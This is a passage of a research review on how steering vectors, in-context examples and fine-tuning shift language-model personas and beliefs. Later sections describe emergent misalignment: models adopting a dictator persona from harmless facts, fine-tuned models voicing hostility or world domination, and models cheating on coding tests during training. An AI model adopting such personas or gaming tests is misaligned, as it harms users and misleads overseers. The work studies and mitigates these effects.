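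The unknown bias of a coin can take any value from 0 to 1, so a prior over it has both an expected value and a firmness, meaning how strongly it resists new evidence. Two observers might both expect 75% heads, one as firmly as if they had already seen 4 tosses and the other as if they had seen 64. After sixteen new tosses with four heads, the first would put the probability of heads at 0.35 and the second at 0.65. To set such a prior, steering would have to control both the expected rate of heads and the number of earlier tosses the prior is equivalent to.

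Neither form of steering achieved this in the 8-billion-parameter models. One-time steering set the expected rate but gave it too little weight. Continuous steering has the opposite problem, because its effect doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a vector triples the odds of heads at every step. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the steered model would still predict heads with probability 0.75, while the observer with the prior worth 64 tosses would have dropped to 0.52. A constant offset therefore acts more like a scale that always reads too high than like a prior. One-time steering in Qwen3.8-27B came closest to behaving like an ordinary belief, but nobody has shown that its weight can be adjusted.

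### From coins to personas

It is hard to say which of these cases a persona resembles. If a model chooses between a few distinct characters, the version with fixed concepts may be adequate. If it estimates how callous a speaker is on a continuous scale, the firmness of that estimate matters, and a prompt with many examples should make it harder to change than a steering vector would.

The coin task differs from a persona in other ways. The counts of heads and tails contain everything relevant about a series of tosses, but one revealing answer may be better evidence about a character than ten bland ones. Contrary evidence about a character is also more ambiguous than a contrary toss, because a cruel character can have a reason to be kind. Finally, the coin vector represents a property of the current prompt, while a persona vector may draw on a character that the model learned in pretraining.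 This could give the steered persona more support than a belief about a coin gets from a few altered activations in a list of tosses.

The closest evidence on personas concerns how long a role lasts in conversation. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave two models one of six roles, such as a mergers lawyer or a cashier, through a system prompt, a vector or both. A judge model scored how well each answer fitted the role, from 0 to 3, over 18 conversations of 30 turns. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

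| Method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Vector on every generated token | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| System prompt and weaker vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |

The role faded with every method, with no reliable difference in rate between steering and prompting. When the two were combined, the role started stronger but faded faster. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steered role was weaker than the prompted one from the start. With only 18 conversations per method, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference in how fast the role faded. They also measured fading over time, which may have little to do with how well a role withstands contrary evidence.

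An experimenter could test that by using examples in one prompt and a steering vector in another to make a model equally likely to give psychopathic answers. The experimenter could then add the same remorseful answers to both prompts and see in which one that likelihood fell sooner.

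## Whether beliefs lie along straight directions

Bigelow and colleagues derived the constant effect of steering from the linear representation hypothesis. Their derivation requires that a persona correspond to one direction in activation space, and that this direction mean the same thing in every prompt and at every steering strength. The evidence for such directions is good for some concepts and poor for others. Researchers disagree partly because they use "linear representation hypothesis" to refer to several different claims.

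### Reading, steering and adding

Bigelow and colleagues list three phenomena that people call linear:

- Reading: a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, called a linear probe, recovers the concept.
- Steering: adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the output.
- Composition: every activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

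A concept can satisfy one of these without the others. Suppose a network stores a low, medium or high expectation as the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). A linear probe can recover the expectation perfectly from the first number. But the midpoint of the straight line from low to high is (1, 0), which the network never produces by itself. The probe classifies this point as "medium", but the later layers may process it differently from (1, 1).

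The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the direction that adds it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose an activation gains (1, 0) when a text is about a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. The probe (1, −1) detects cats and ignores happiness, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would add two units of "cat" and remove one of "happy".

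Lee and colleagues stress in their survey that a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Success also depends on how the experimenter defines the feature. They describe a network trained on Othello games in which linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time. A persona defined by a questionnaire could likewise be a poor match for whatever the model represents.

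The survey lists studies that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning. Other studies found that models arrange weekdays and months in circles and numbers in a spiral. Researchers found no linear representation for relations whose members rarely appear together in the training text, such as a company and its chief executive.

These counterexamples refute the strong hypothesis that all features are directions, but they can't refute the weaker claim that some are, because its defenders can always exclude the features that don't fit. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which model, layer, feature and set of inputs each claim covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is several related hypotheses.

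### When concept directions are parallel

For theoretical support, Bigelow and colleagues rely on Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Park and colleagues study the last step of the computation, in which the network compares its final activation λ(x) with a vector γ(y) for each word y:

score of y = λ(x)·γ(y)

They define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept is linear if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way. Because log-odds are differences between scores,

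log-odds of "queen" against "king" = λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

and the shared direction works as a probe for gender.

Park and colleagues steer with a second direction, taken from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They proved that adding this vector raises the odds of the target concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it, as a word's language can vary independently of its gender. The proof assumes that concepts are binary and that the output word determines their values.

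"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" found a common direction in Llama 2 7B for each of 27 concepts except the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding a small amount of the male-to-female vector changed the most probable word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

In this work the differences are parallel by definition. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which they must be parallel. If a concept's log-odds are the same constant for every word pair and in every context that leaves the concept open, then any two differences have the same dot product with the activation in each such context. The two can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all those activations, so they are parallel within the space the activations span.

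The condition holds if the concept is independent of all others, but Jiang and colleagues call it potentially restrictive. Bigelow and colleagues write it as an equality between the odds of a concept given the prompt and its prior odds. Taken literally, this means that the prompt contains no evidence about the persona, so the condition fits many-shot prompts especially badly. The directions could still be parallel, because Jiang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent (the usual training procedure) pushes the differences towards a common direction even without this condition.

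A bigger gap is that both theories cover only the final activation, where persona steering could not work. If we ignore normalisation, adding a fixed vector there changes the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" by the same amount for every question. But the psychopath's answer is "No" to half of the questions, so the vector would make that persona's answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other. For the vector to make it more likely on both, later layers must combine the vector with the content of the question. The success of persona steering is therefore evidence about the middle layers, which these theorems don't describe. Lee and colleagues note that experiments generally find the clearest linear structure in those layers, and that nobody has fully explained why.

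### Curved beliefs about numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task where they knew what the model should believe. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that curve. The model's belief has two parts, a mean and a spread (the standard deviation), and both can be read from these probabilities.

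The researchers recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 with a spread of 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. In both cases the activations formed a smooth but strongly curved surface. Other Llama, LFM and OLMo models produced similar shapes.

Linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. However, each mean had its own probe, and the probe's direction changed gradually from one mean to the next. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further up the scale. Bigelow and colleagues derive log-odds equal to w·v + k, with the same w for every activation v, but here w depends on where v lies.

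Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the belief from a mean of 300 to 500. They subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference, as in contrastive activation addition. The mean shifted, but the spread grew far beyond 100. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Steering with the difference between two probes also widened the spread. Following a path along the gradually changing probes kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

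Two simple calculations help interpret the widening. If the scores for the possible numbers changed linearly with the activation, the log-probabilities at the halfway point would be the average of those at the two ends. For ideal bell curves centred on 300 and 700, each with spread 100, this average gives another bell curve with mean 500 and spread 100. If the model instead gave equal weight to two fixed hypotheses, its prediction would be an equal mixture of the two curves, with mean 500 and spread √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

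The widening is evidence against linear scores, but a change of prior between two fixed hypotheses would also widen the prediction. Steering along a straight line therefore fails if the aim is a confident belief in 500, but it might be correct if the aim is uncertainty between 300 and 700. The spread alone can't distinguish a mixture of the two hypotheses, which would have two humps, from a vaguer prediction with one broad hump.

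Sarfati and colleagues also tested composition, which failed more clearly. They measured how the activation changed when only the mean varied and when only the spread varied, then added the two changes to predict activations for other combinations of mean and spread. The predictions did not match the real activations.

### What happens after a sudden switch

The same task shows how a belief moves in response to new evidence, without steering. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700 and the same spread. The predicted mean quickly moved to 700, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

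A Bayesian observer who assumed that the source never changes would adapt much more slowly. After 1,000 numbers from the old source and 300 from the new one, it would still predict a mean of 392 and a spread of 196. The model's faster response agrees with the coin-flip studies, in which models gave recent observations more weight. When the source switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches, as though it had learned to predict them.

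The model passed through a state of high uncertainty as it moved from one mean to the other, rather than following the curve of beliefs with a spread of 100. A wide prediction halfway between two beliefs therefore does not by itself mean that steering has damaged the model, though nobody has shown that the steered activations resemble those after a switch.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

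The number task is unusual, and most of its results come from a model with only a billion weights. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. These also form a curve because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring answers.

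If straight lines were the right measure, the straight distance between two activations should predict how far apart the corresponding outputs are. Distance along the curve predicted it better in all four tasks:

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

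Steering experiments gave the same result. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more probable than any answer of the right kind. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also reports distortions in activation space and proposes a general method for steering along curved paths.

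The belief dynamics model's lead authors, Bigelow and Wurgaft, worked on both the number study and this one. Neither study tested a persona. The model has to represent the order of the weekdays, whereas a yes/no trait has no intermediate values that steering must pass through in order.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues more generally that adding more of a direction doesn't always give more of the same concept, and that adding two directions doesn't always combine their concepts. For the first claim, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment, depending only on which of four strengths it is multiplied by. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when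 added together.

The first result is impossible in the belief dynamics model because, with only one concept and its complement, the term a·m can only rise or only fall as m grows. The result is possible when several outcomes compete, even if every score is linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the probability of most words rises and then falls in such a model, so four tasks could each be the most probable in turn.

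Competition could also explain the second result. In this invented example, each number is a task's score relative to an ordinary answer, and the effects of the two vectors add exactly:

| Steering | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First vector | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Second vector | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both vectors | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The first vector looks like a vector for A and the second like one for B. Each also contains some of C, which becomes visible only when their effects on A and B cancel. Hewitt attributes the results to highly non-linear processing. That may be right, particularly if a single answer could satisfy several of the tasks. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to measure the log-odds of every task at many strengths. Under either explanation, a vector's effect at one strength does not establish what it represents.

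It is less clear how much this result applies to vectors made from a difference of means. Hewitt used gradient descent to search a high-dimensional space for vectors that behaved this way, which can show that strange directions exist but not that they are common. The two sets of texts completely determine a difference of means, so there is no comparable search that could give it strange behaviour.

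Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider a difference of means more natural. Averages of activations are odd objects too, and vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better and with less loss of quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

When Bigelow and colleagues steered a model with difference-of-means vectors, the probability of the matching answer rose steadily with steering strength, within a moderate range. This is direct evidence that adding more of those vectors produces more of the same persona, and Hewitt's first experiment does not overturn it. There is much less evidence that the effects of different vectors add up when the vectors are combined. Zeng and colleagues found that some pairs of persona vectors, which are also differences of means, cancelled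 each other.

### Directions that change during a conversation

The derivation also holds only if a direction keeps its effect as the prompt grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with both answers and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false. They then replayed a conversation and applied the same probe to questions after each turn.

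In a simple trial, the user told the model it was "opposite day", and two examples showed the model giving false answers. The probe's readings reversed, so it now labeled false answers as true. The probe might have detected only which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe to work on opposite day as well.

The new probe still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic of the conversation. In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Afterwards the probe read false answers about these subjects as true, while its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99%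 to 95%.

The changes seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. Two science fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

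These reversals are consistent with the belief dynamics model. If examples change a belief, the activations should move along the belief's direction, and a fixed probe's reading should change. It would be a problem for the model only if the same amount of steering along that direction started to have a different effect, because *a* would then depend on the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues found one such case. They steered along a direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. So *a* can change sign, though the evidence comes from a single conversation, and the direction was not the one from the earlier probes. Bigelow and colleagues saw no such reversal with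 up to 128 examples, but their examples all had the same format and supported the same persona.

### Where a straight line is good enough

Even where beliefs lie along a curve, a short straight step stays close to it. On a circle of radius 10, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 away from the circle, and a step of length 5 ends about 1.2 away. Steering strength sets the length of the step, so five times the strength gives roughly 25 times the error. This may be one reason steering is regular at moderate strengths while answers fall to chance at large ones.

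A yes/no question about one trait also requires little precision, because the activation only has to cross a boundary, and exactly where it lands on the other side matters little. Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on such questions, and a constant a describes the average answers well. Even so, results are better for some traits than others, especially those whose paired training activations differ in similar directions, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also found.

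The straight-line approximation fails when the intermediate states matter, as they do for the mean of a list of numbers or the days of the week. It is also unreliable for combining several traits, and for reusing a vector after a conversation has put the model in a different role.

The first of these problems could also affect personas. A half-strength push towards psychopathy might produce a mildly callous character, or a model that puts some probability on the polite assistant and some on a complete psychopath. Both could answer "Yes" to a question with probability 0.5. Over a whole conversation, though, the mildly callous character would be slightly cold throughout, while the mixture might settle into one of its two characters.

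## How a few examples can shift a whole persona

Bigelow and colleagues took their examples and test questions from the same questionnaires, so a model could have learned to answer one questionnaire as a psychopath would without changing in any other way. If examples shift a whole persona, they should also change answers on subjects they never mention. Researchers found in 2026 that this happens, even when every example is harmless, and Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect it.

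### One character against many small rules

Suppose a prompt contains questions about the speaker's birthplace, diet, favourite composer and so on, with answers that the default assistant would not give. The speaker could be the usual assistant, with each answer a separate exception, or a particular historical figure of whom all the answers are true.

In this invented example, each exception has a probability of 0.05, so k of them together have a probability of 0.05^k. The historical figure has a prior probability of only 1 in 10,000, but he would give each answer with probability 0.5. The odds of the figure against the exceptions are then about

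(1/10,000) × (0.5/0.05)^k = 10^(k−4)

The table's last column is about an unrelated political question. The figure would give a cruel answer with probability 0.8, and the assistant would do so with probability 0.01.

| Facts | Odds of the figure | Belief in the figure | Probability of a cruel answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
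| 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

None of the facts mentions politics, but the fourth and fifth together raise the probability of a cruel answer to a political question from 0.08 to 0.73. If the model had treated each fact as a separate exception, its political answers would not have changed.

This works only if the facts are varied. If the prompt just repeated the birthplace in different words, a single exception would cover every repetition. Both hypotheses would then predict the repetitions equally well, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 no matter how many the prompt included.

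Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. MacKay (2003) explained in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that it follows from probability theory and needs no built-in preference for simplicity. His example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula. If the first number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the constant-step theory gives this sequence a probability of about 0.0001. The cubic theory allows so many combinations of coefficients that it gives the sequence a probability of only 2.5 × 10^−12. With equal priors, the constant-step theory is about forty million times as probable as the cubic one.

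The penalty for complexity depends on how much a hypothesis leaves open. Pretraining has already taught the model what the historical figure was like, so naming him takes only one choice, compared with six for a list of six exceptions. He therefore incurs a smaller penalty than the list, even though he may seem more complicated than a rule about one answer.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers show this preference. They trained small networks on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. A three-symbol rule can imitate any one-symbol rule, so a sequence from a one-symbol rule never contradicts it. On such sequences, the trained networks nevertheless predicted from the last symbol alone. For a long sequence of T symbols, Bayes' rule favours the same choice, because

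log-probability of the sequence ≈ log-probability under the best fit − (number of free parameters / 2)·log T

With an alphabet of three symbols, a one-symbol rule has 6 free parameters and a three-symbol rule has 54. If both fit a sequence of 300 symbols equally well, the one-symbol rule gains 24 × 5.7, or about 137, in log-odds over the three-symbol rule.

Networks trained only on three-symbol rules did not prefer the simpler hypothesis, so a network must have seen that hypothesis in training to prefer it. Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", and it followed the copying rule. That result is weaker evidence, because copying may be more common in GPT-4's training text and so have a higher prior.

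### Harmless facts about a notorious figure

Berczi, Kim, Ududec and Requeima applied the argument to personas in *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers about details of a notorious dictator's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. The facts were harmless, and none was meant to identify him on its own.

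They then asked five questions about identity, including the speaker's name and year of birth, and five unrelated questions, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. For each number of facts, they asked every question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers of each kind. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the identity answers matched the dictator and to score the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

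The share of answers that matched the dictator rose along an S-shaped curve, which the belief dynamics model fitted well. It reached one half at about six facts and nearly 100% by fifteen. The alignment scores fell over the same range, by an amount that depended on the questions:

| Questions | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|
| The five unrelated questions | 92 | 53 |
| A broader set of 38 questions | 91 | 74 |
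| Only the emergent-misalignment questions in the broader set | 91 | 68 |

The broader set includes many questions, especially about AI and society, that the dictator's persona hardly affects. Berczi and colleagues also report 20–30% alignment for Llama after 32 facts, but don't explain why the table gives 53. An average score can't show whether the model had settled into one character.

The midpoint of six facts is also hard to interpret. Someone who knew the history might recognise the dictator after two or three, so the model's slower rise may partly reflect how readily it speaks as him once it has recognised him. Berczi and colleagues consider most personas induced this way to be role-play.

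GPT-4.1 identified as the dictator in at most about 90% of answers, and its alignment fell only to 70–80. Qwen3-Next 80B adopted the persona more slowly than Llama, and gpt-oss-120b was the most resistant. But these differences depend on the persona as well as the model. When the examples pointed to the killer robot of the first *Terminator* film, GPT-4.1's answers matched that character 44% of the time after one example and 70–79% after more. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples. In Bayesian terms, each model would need its own prior for each persona, so no single number could describe how easily a model adopts a new one.

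### Which personas the facts can reach

A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. As the models saw more facts about a persona, their rate of adopting it rose along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% within three to ten facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but when they adopted harmful ones, they expressed the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

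Facts about harmless people served as a control and did not cause misalignment. The misalignment therefore depended on whom the facts described, as the Bayesian argument predicts. If a long and unusual prompt weakened a model's safety training whatever it contained, the harmless facts should have caused misalignment too.

By the same argument, a few examples should shift a model only to a persona that its training data covered well. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, small networks could not pick up a concept from a prompt if it was absent from their training. Likewise, a model trained on little text about a figure has no basis for predicting that the facts about that person occur together, so the figure explains them no better than separate exceptions do. An obscure figure would probably also have a lower prior.

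Berczi and colleagues found no persona shift with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, even with 90 examples. They suggest that these lists have no coherent, widely represented character behind them. This explanation is at best incomplete. The lists come from work by Betley and colleagues on how fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. If fine-tuning on a list has broad effects, the model must have some broader concept that connects the list's items. The examples may then have failed to shift the persona because they provided too little evidence for that concept, or because prompts and training draw on different associations.

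*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that models inferred a persona even from yes/no answers to nonsense questions, and then acted on it when they answered questions about safety.

### Emergent misalignment from examples

Showing a model bad behaviour in one narrow area is a more direct way to make it misbehave than giving it biographical facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it express hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in a prompt produced emergent misalignment without fine-tuning.

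The Occam argument also applies to a series of subtly harmful medical answers. If the answers cover many illnesses and treatments, a careless or malicious speaker may explain them better than a collection of separate mistakes. But a single rule such as "give bad medical advice" would explain them just as well, so the argument does not imply that narrow examples will always have broad effects. The outcome depends on the prior probability of the broad character relative to that of the narrow rule.

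Experiments with demonstrations of bad behaviour also provide weaker evidence for an inferred persona than experiments with harmless biographical facts. A model that has read many harmful answers might give another by imitating their general style, without inferring anything about a character. A fact about someone's favourite music contains no harmful behaviour to imitate.

### Evidence against a persona

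Examples that contradict a persona should likewise make it less probable. Berczi and colleagues tested this on a persona they had created by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about the dictator. They filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no body and doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as the dictator in 71% of answers, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as the dictator in 99% of answers, and contrary examples recovered only 14%.

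Contrary examples may shift the log-odds as much after five passes as after two, although the post describes the prior after five passes as too concentrated for examples to shift. In log-odds, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6. If the examples subtract 2.1 in both cases, the probability falls from 0.71 to 0.23 after two passes, a 68% reduction, but only from 0.99 to 0.92 after five passes, a 7% reduction. Most of the difference could therefore come from the flat top of the S-shaped curve, with no change in how the model responds to evidence. This is a rough check, because it treats lost alignment as proportional to belief in the persona and the log-odds of a rate near 99% are very uncertain.

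In models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight contrary examples made the dictator persona more probable, which fits poorly with a simple count of evidence. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format brought out the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, until the content of the answers outweighed the format. A Bayesian learner can treat format as evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts only whether each label fits the persona.

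In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about the dictator with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put a formatting tag only on the facts. The model almost always identified as the dictator when the final question had the tag, and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed. A single belief in the persona could not produce both kinds of answer from the same examples. The model behaves as if it had two beliefs, one for tagged text and one for untagged text.

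A similar separation appeared in a model fine-tuned to show the persona only with the tag. Tagged contrary examples reduced the share of tagged questions that the model answered as the dictator from 60% to zero, while untagged ones raised it to 72%. If the two beliefs were fully independent, untagged examples should have had no effect. They may have confirmed the rule linking the persona to the tag, but with about 100 answers per condition, the 12-point increase could also be chance.

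### Fine-tuning as a lasting change of prior

Unlike examples, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation. Berczi and colleagues proposed that both act on the same scale:

log-odds of the persona = original prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from examples

On this view, fine-tuning makes permanent the change that Bigelow and colleagues think steering makes temporarily. Evidence from models' activations gives this idea some support. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions,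 and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant.

Steering could reproduce the effect. Adding one of these features to a Gemma 3 27B model that had not learned the harmful advice made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning ever did. Subtracting features from misaligned models sometimes reduced the rate to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment, but even among the candidates Vetter and colleagues selected, only a fifth did. Different features also produced different kinds of bad answers. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to declarations of world domination and another to rigid views about gender. These differences are hard to reconcile with a single misaligned persona that becomes more or less likely. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, also question whether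 fine-tuning produces one consistent character.

Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did once a language model had turned their content into instructions and responses. One possible Bayesian explanation is that a response to an instruction is evidence about the assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two kinds of text also differed in style and in who wrote them.

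If fine-tuning shifts a prior, its outcome should depend on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the base model and the instruction-tuned one. The result is consistent with the prior affecting the outcome, but activations also encode the subject of each question, and some subjects may simply be more prone to misaligned answers.

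### When a new habit spreads

A single shift in the prior should affect a model under every prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that the reach of fine-tuning depends on the context in which it takes place. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B under 15 different system prompts to mention goblins, shorten their reasoning, flatter users or cheat on coding tests. For each of the 120 resulting models, they calculated

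narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far the activations under each system prompt were from those under the default prompt. Behaviour learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. For example, goblin behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

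Zhao and colleagues also deliberately reduced the distance from the default. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would under the default prompt, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. The narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. The same initial training reduced the narrowness of goblin mentions only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default does not fully explain narrowness.

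They propose that a default persona influences behaviour under every prompt, while local personas matter only under their own prompts. In Bayesian terms, training near the default would change a prior shared by all contexts, and training far from it would change a belief conditional on one context, like the beliefs tied to a tag. Berczi and colleagues' formula would need another level to represent this, because it applies the same fine-tuning shift in every context.

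Some of the apparent narrowness could come from measuring it in percentage points. Suppose fine-tuning adds 4 to the log-odds of a behaviour under every prompt. The rate would rise from 2% to 50% where the log-odds began at −4, but only from 0.03% to 2% where they began at −8. The narrowness would be 48 points even though the log-odds rose equally in both cases. Comparing log-odds before and after training would show how much of the effect is specific to the context.

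If a shared default spreads new habits, keeping that default fixed should limit their spread. During training, Zhao and colleagues penalized any change in the model's responses under the default prompt. In Qwen, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%.

In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But according to the persona hierarchy, cheating should have survived under one of those prompts, the one used in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the cheat, so training rewarded cheating less often. The penalty may therefore help for reasons mostly unrelated to personas.

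### Predicting spread from one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a numerical rule. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. They converted the rates with the probit function, which turns a probability into a position on a bell curve and behaves much like log-odds. The results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line:

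probit(rate on the new subject) = α + β·probit(rate on the training subject)

The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 main pairs. It was largely the same across models, training lengths and learning rates, so training less reduced the unwanted spread mainly because the model learned less. The line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, where it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery.

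A shared persona explains why the rates rise together. If fine-tuning added the same amount to the probit of every answer, one might also expect β to equal 1. It was close to 1 for flattery but usually lower for unsafe advice. This does not rule out an equal shift, because questions on one subject may vary more than those on another. If the probits of individual questions follow a bell curve with standard deviation s₁ on the training subject and s₂ on the new one, an equal shift produces a straight line with

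β = √(1 + s₁²) / √(1 + s₂²)

With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, for example, β is 0.63. A single change of prior could therefore produce both the straight lines and the lower slopes.

It explains the effect of depth less well. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. When they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. For unsafe advice, β was lower for late layers in all ten pairs of subjects. Each comparison used the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain the change unless training also altered how much the answers varied. A simpler explanation is that late layers learn the behaviour more as a habit tied to the training subject and less as a general trait. Depth made almost no difference for flattery.

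If steering and fine-tuning shifted the same prior, we might expect depth to affect both in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5 14B towards unsafe answers, at many layers and strengths. Steering worked best in the middle of the network, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. But at many layers, steering produced too few unsafe answers to measure the slope reliably, so they could have missed a weaker version of the same trend.

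## Whether the model only speaks differently or also holds and does different things

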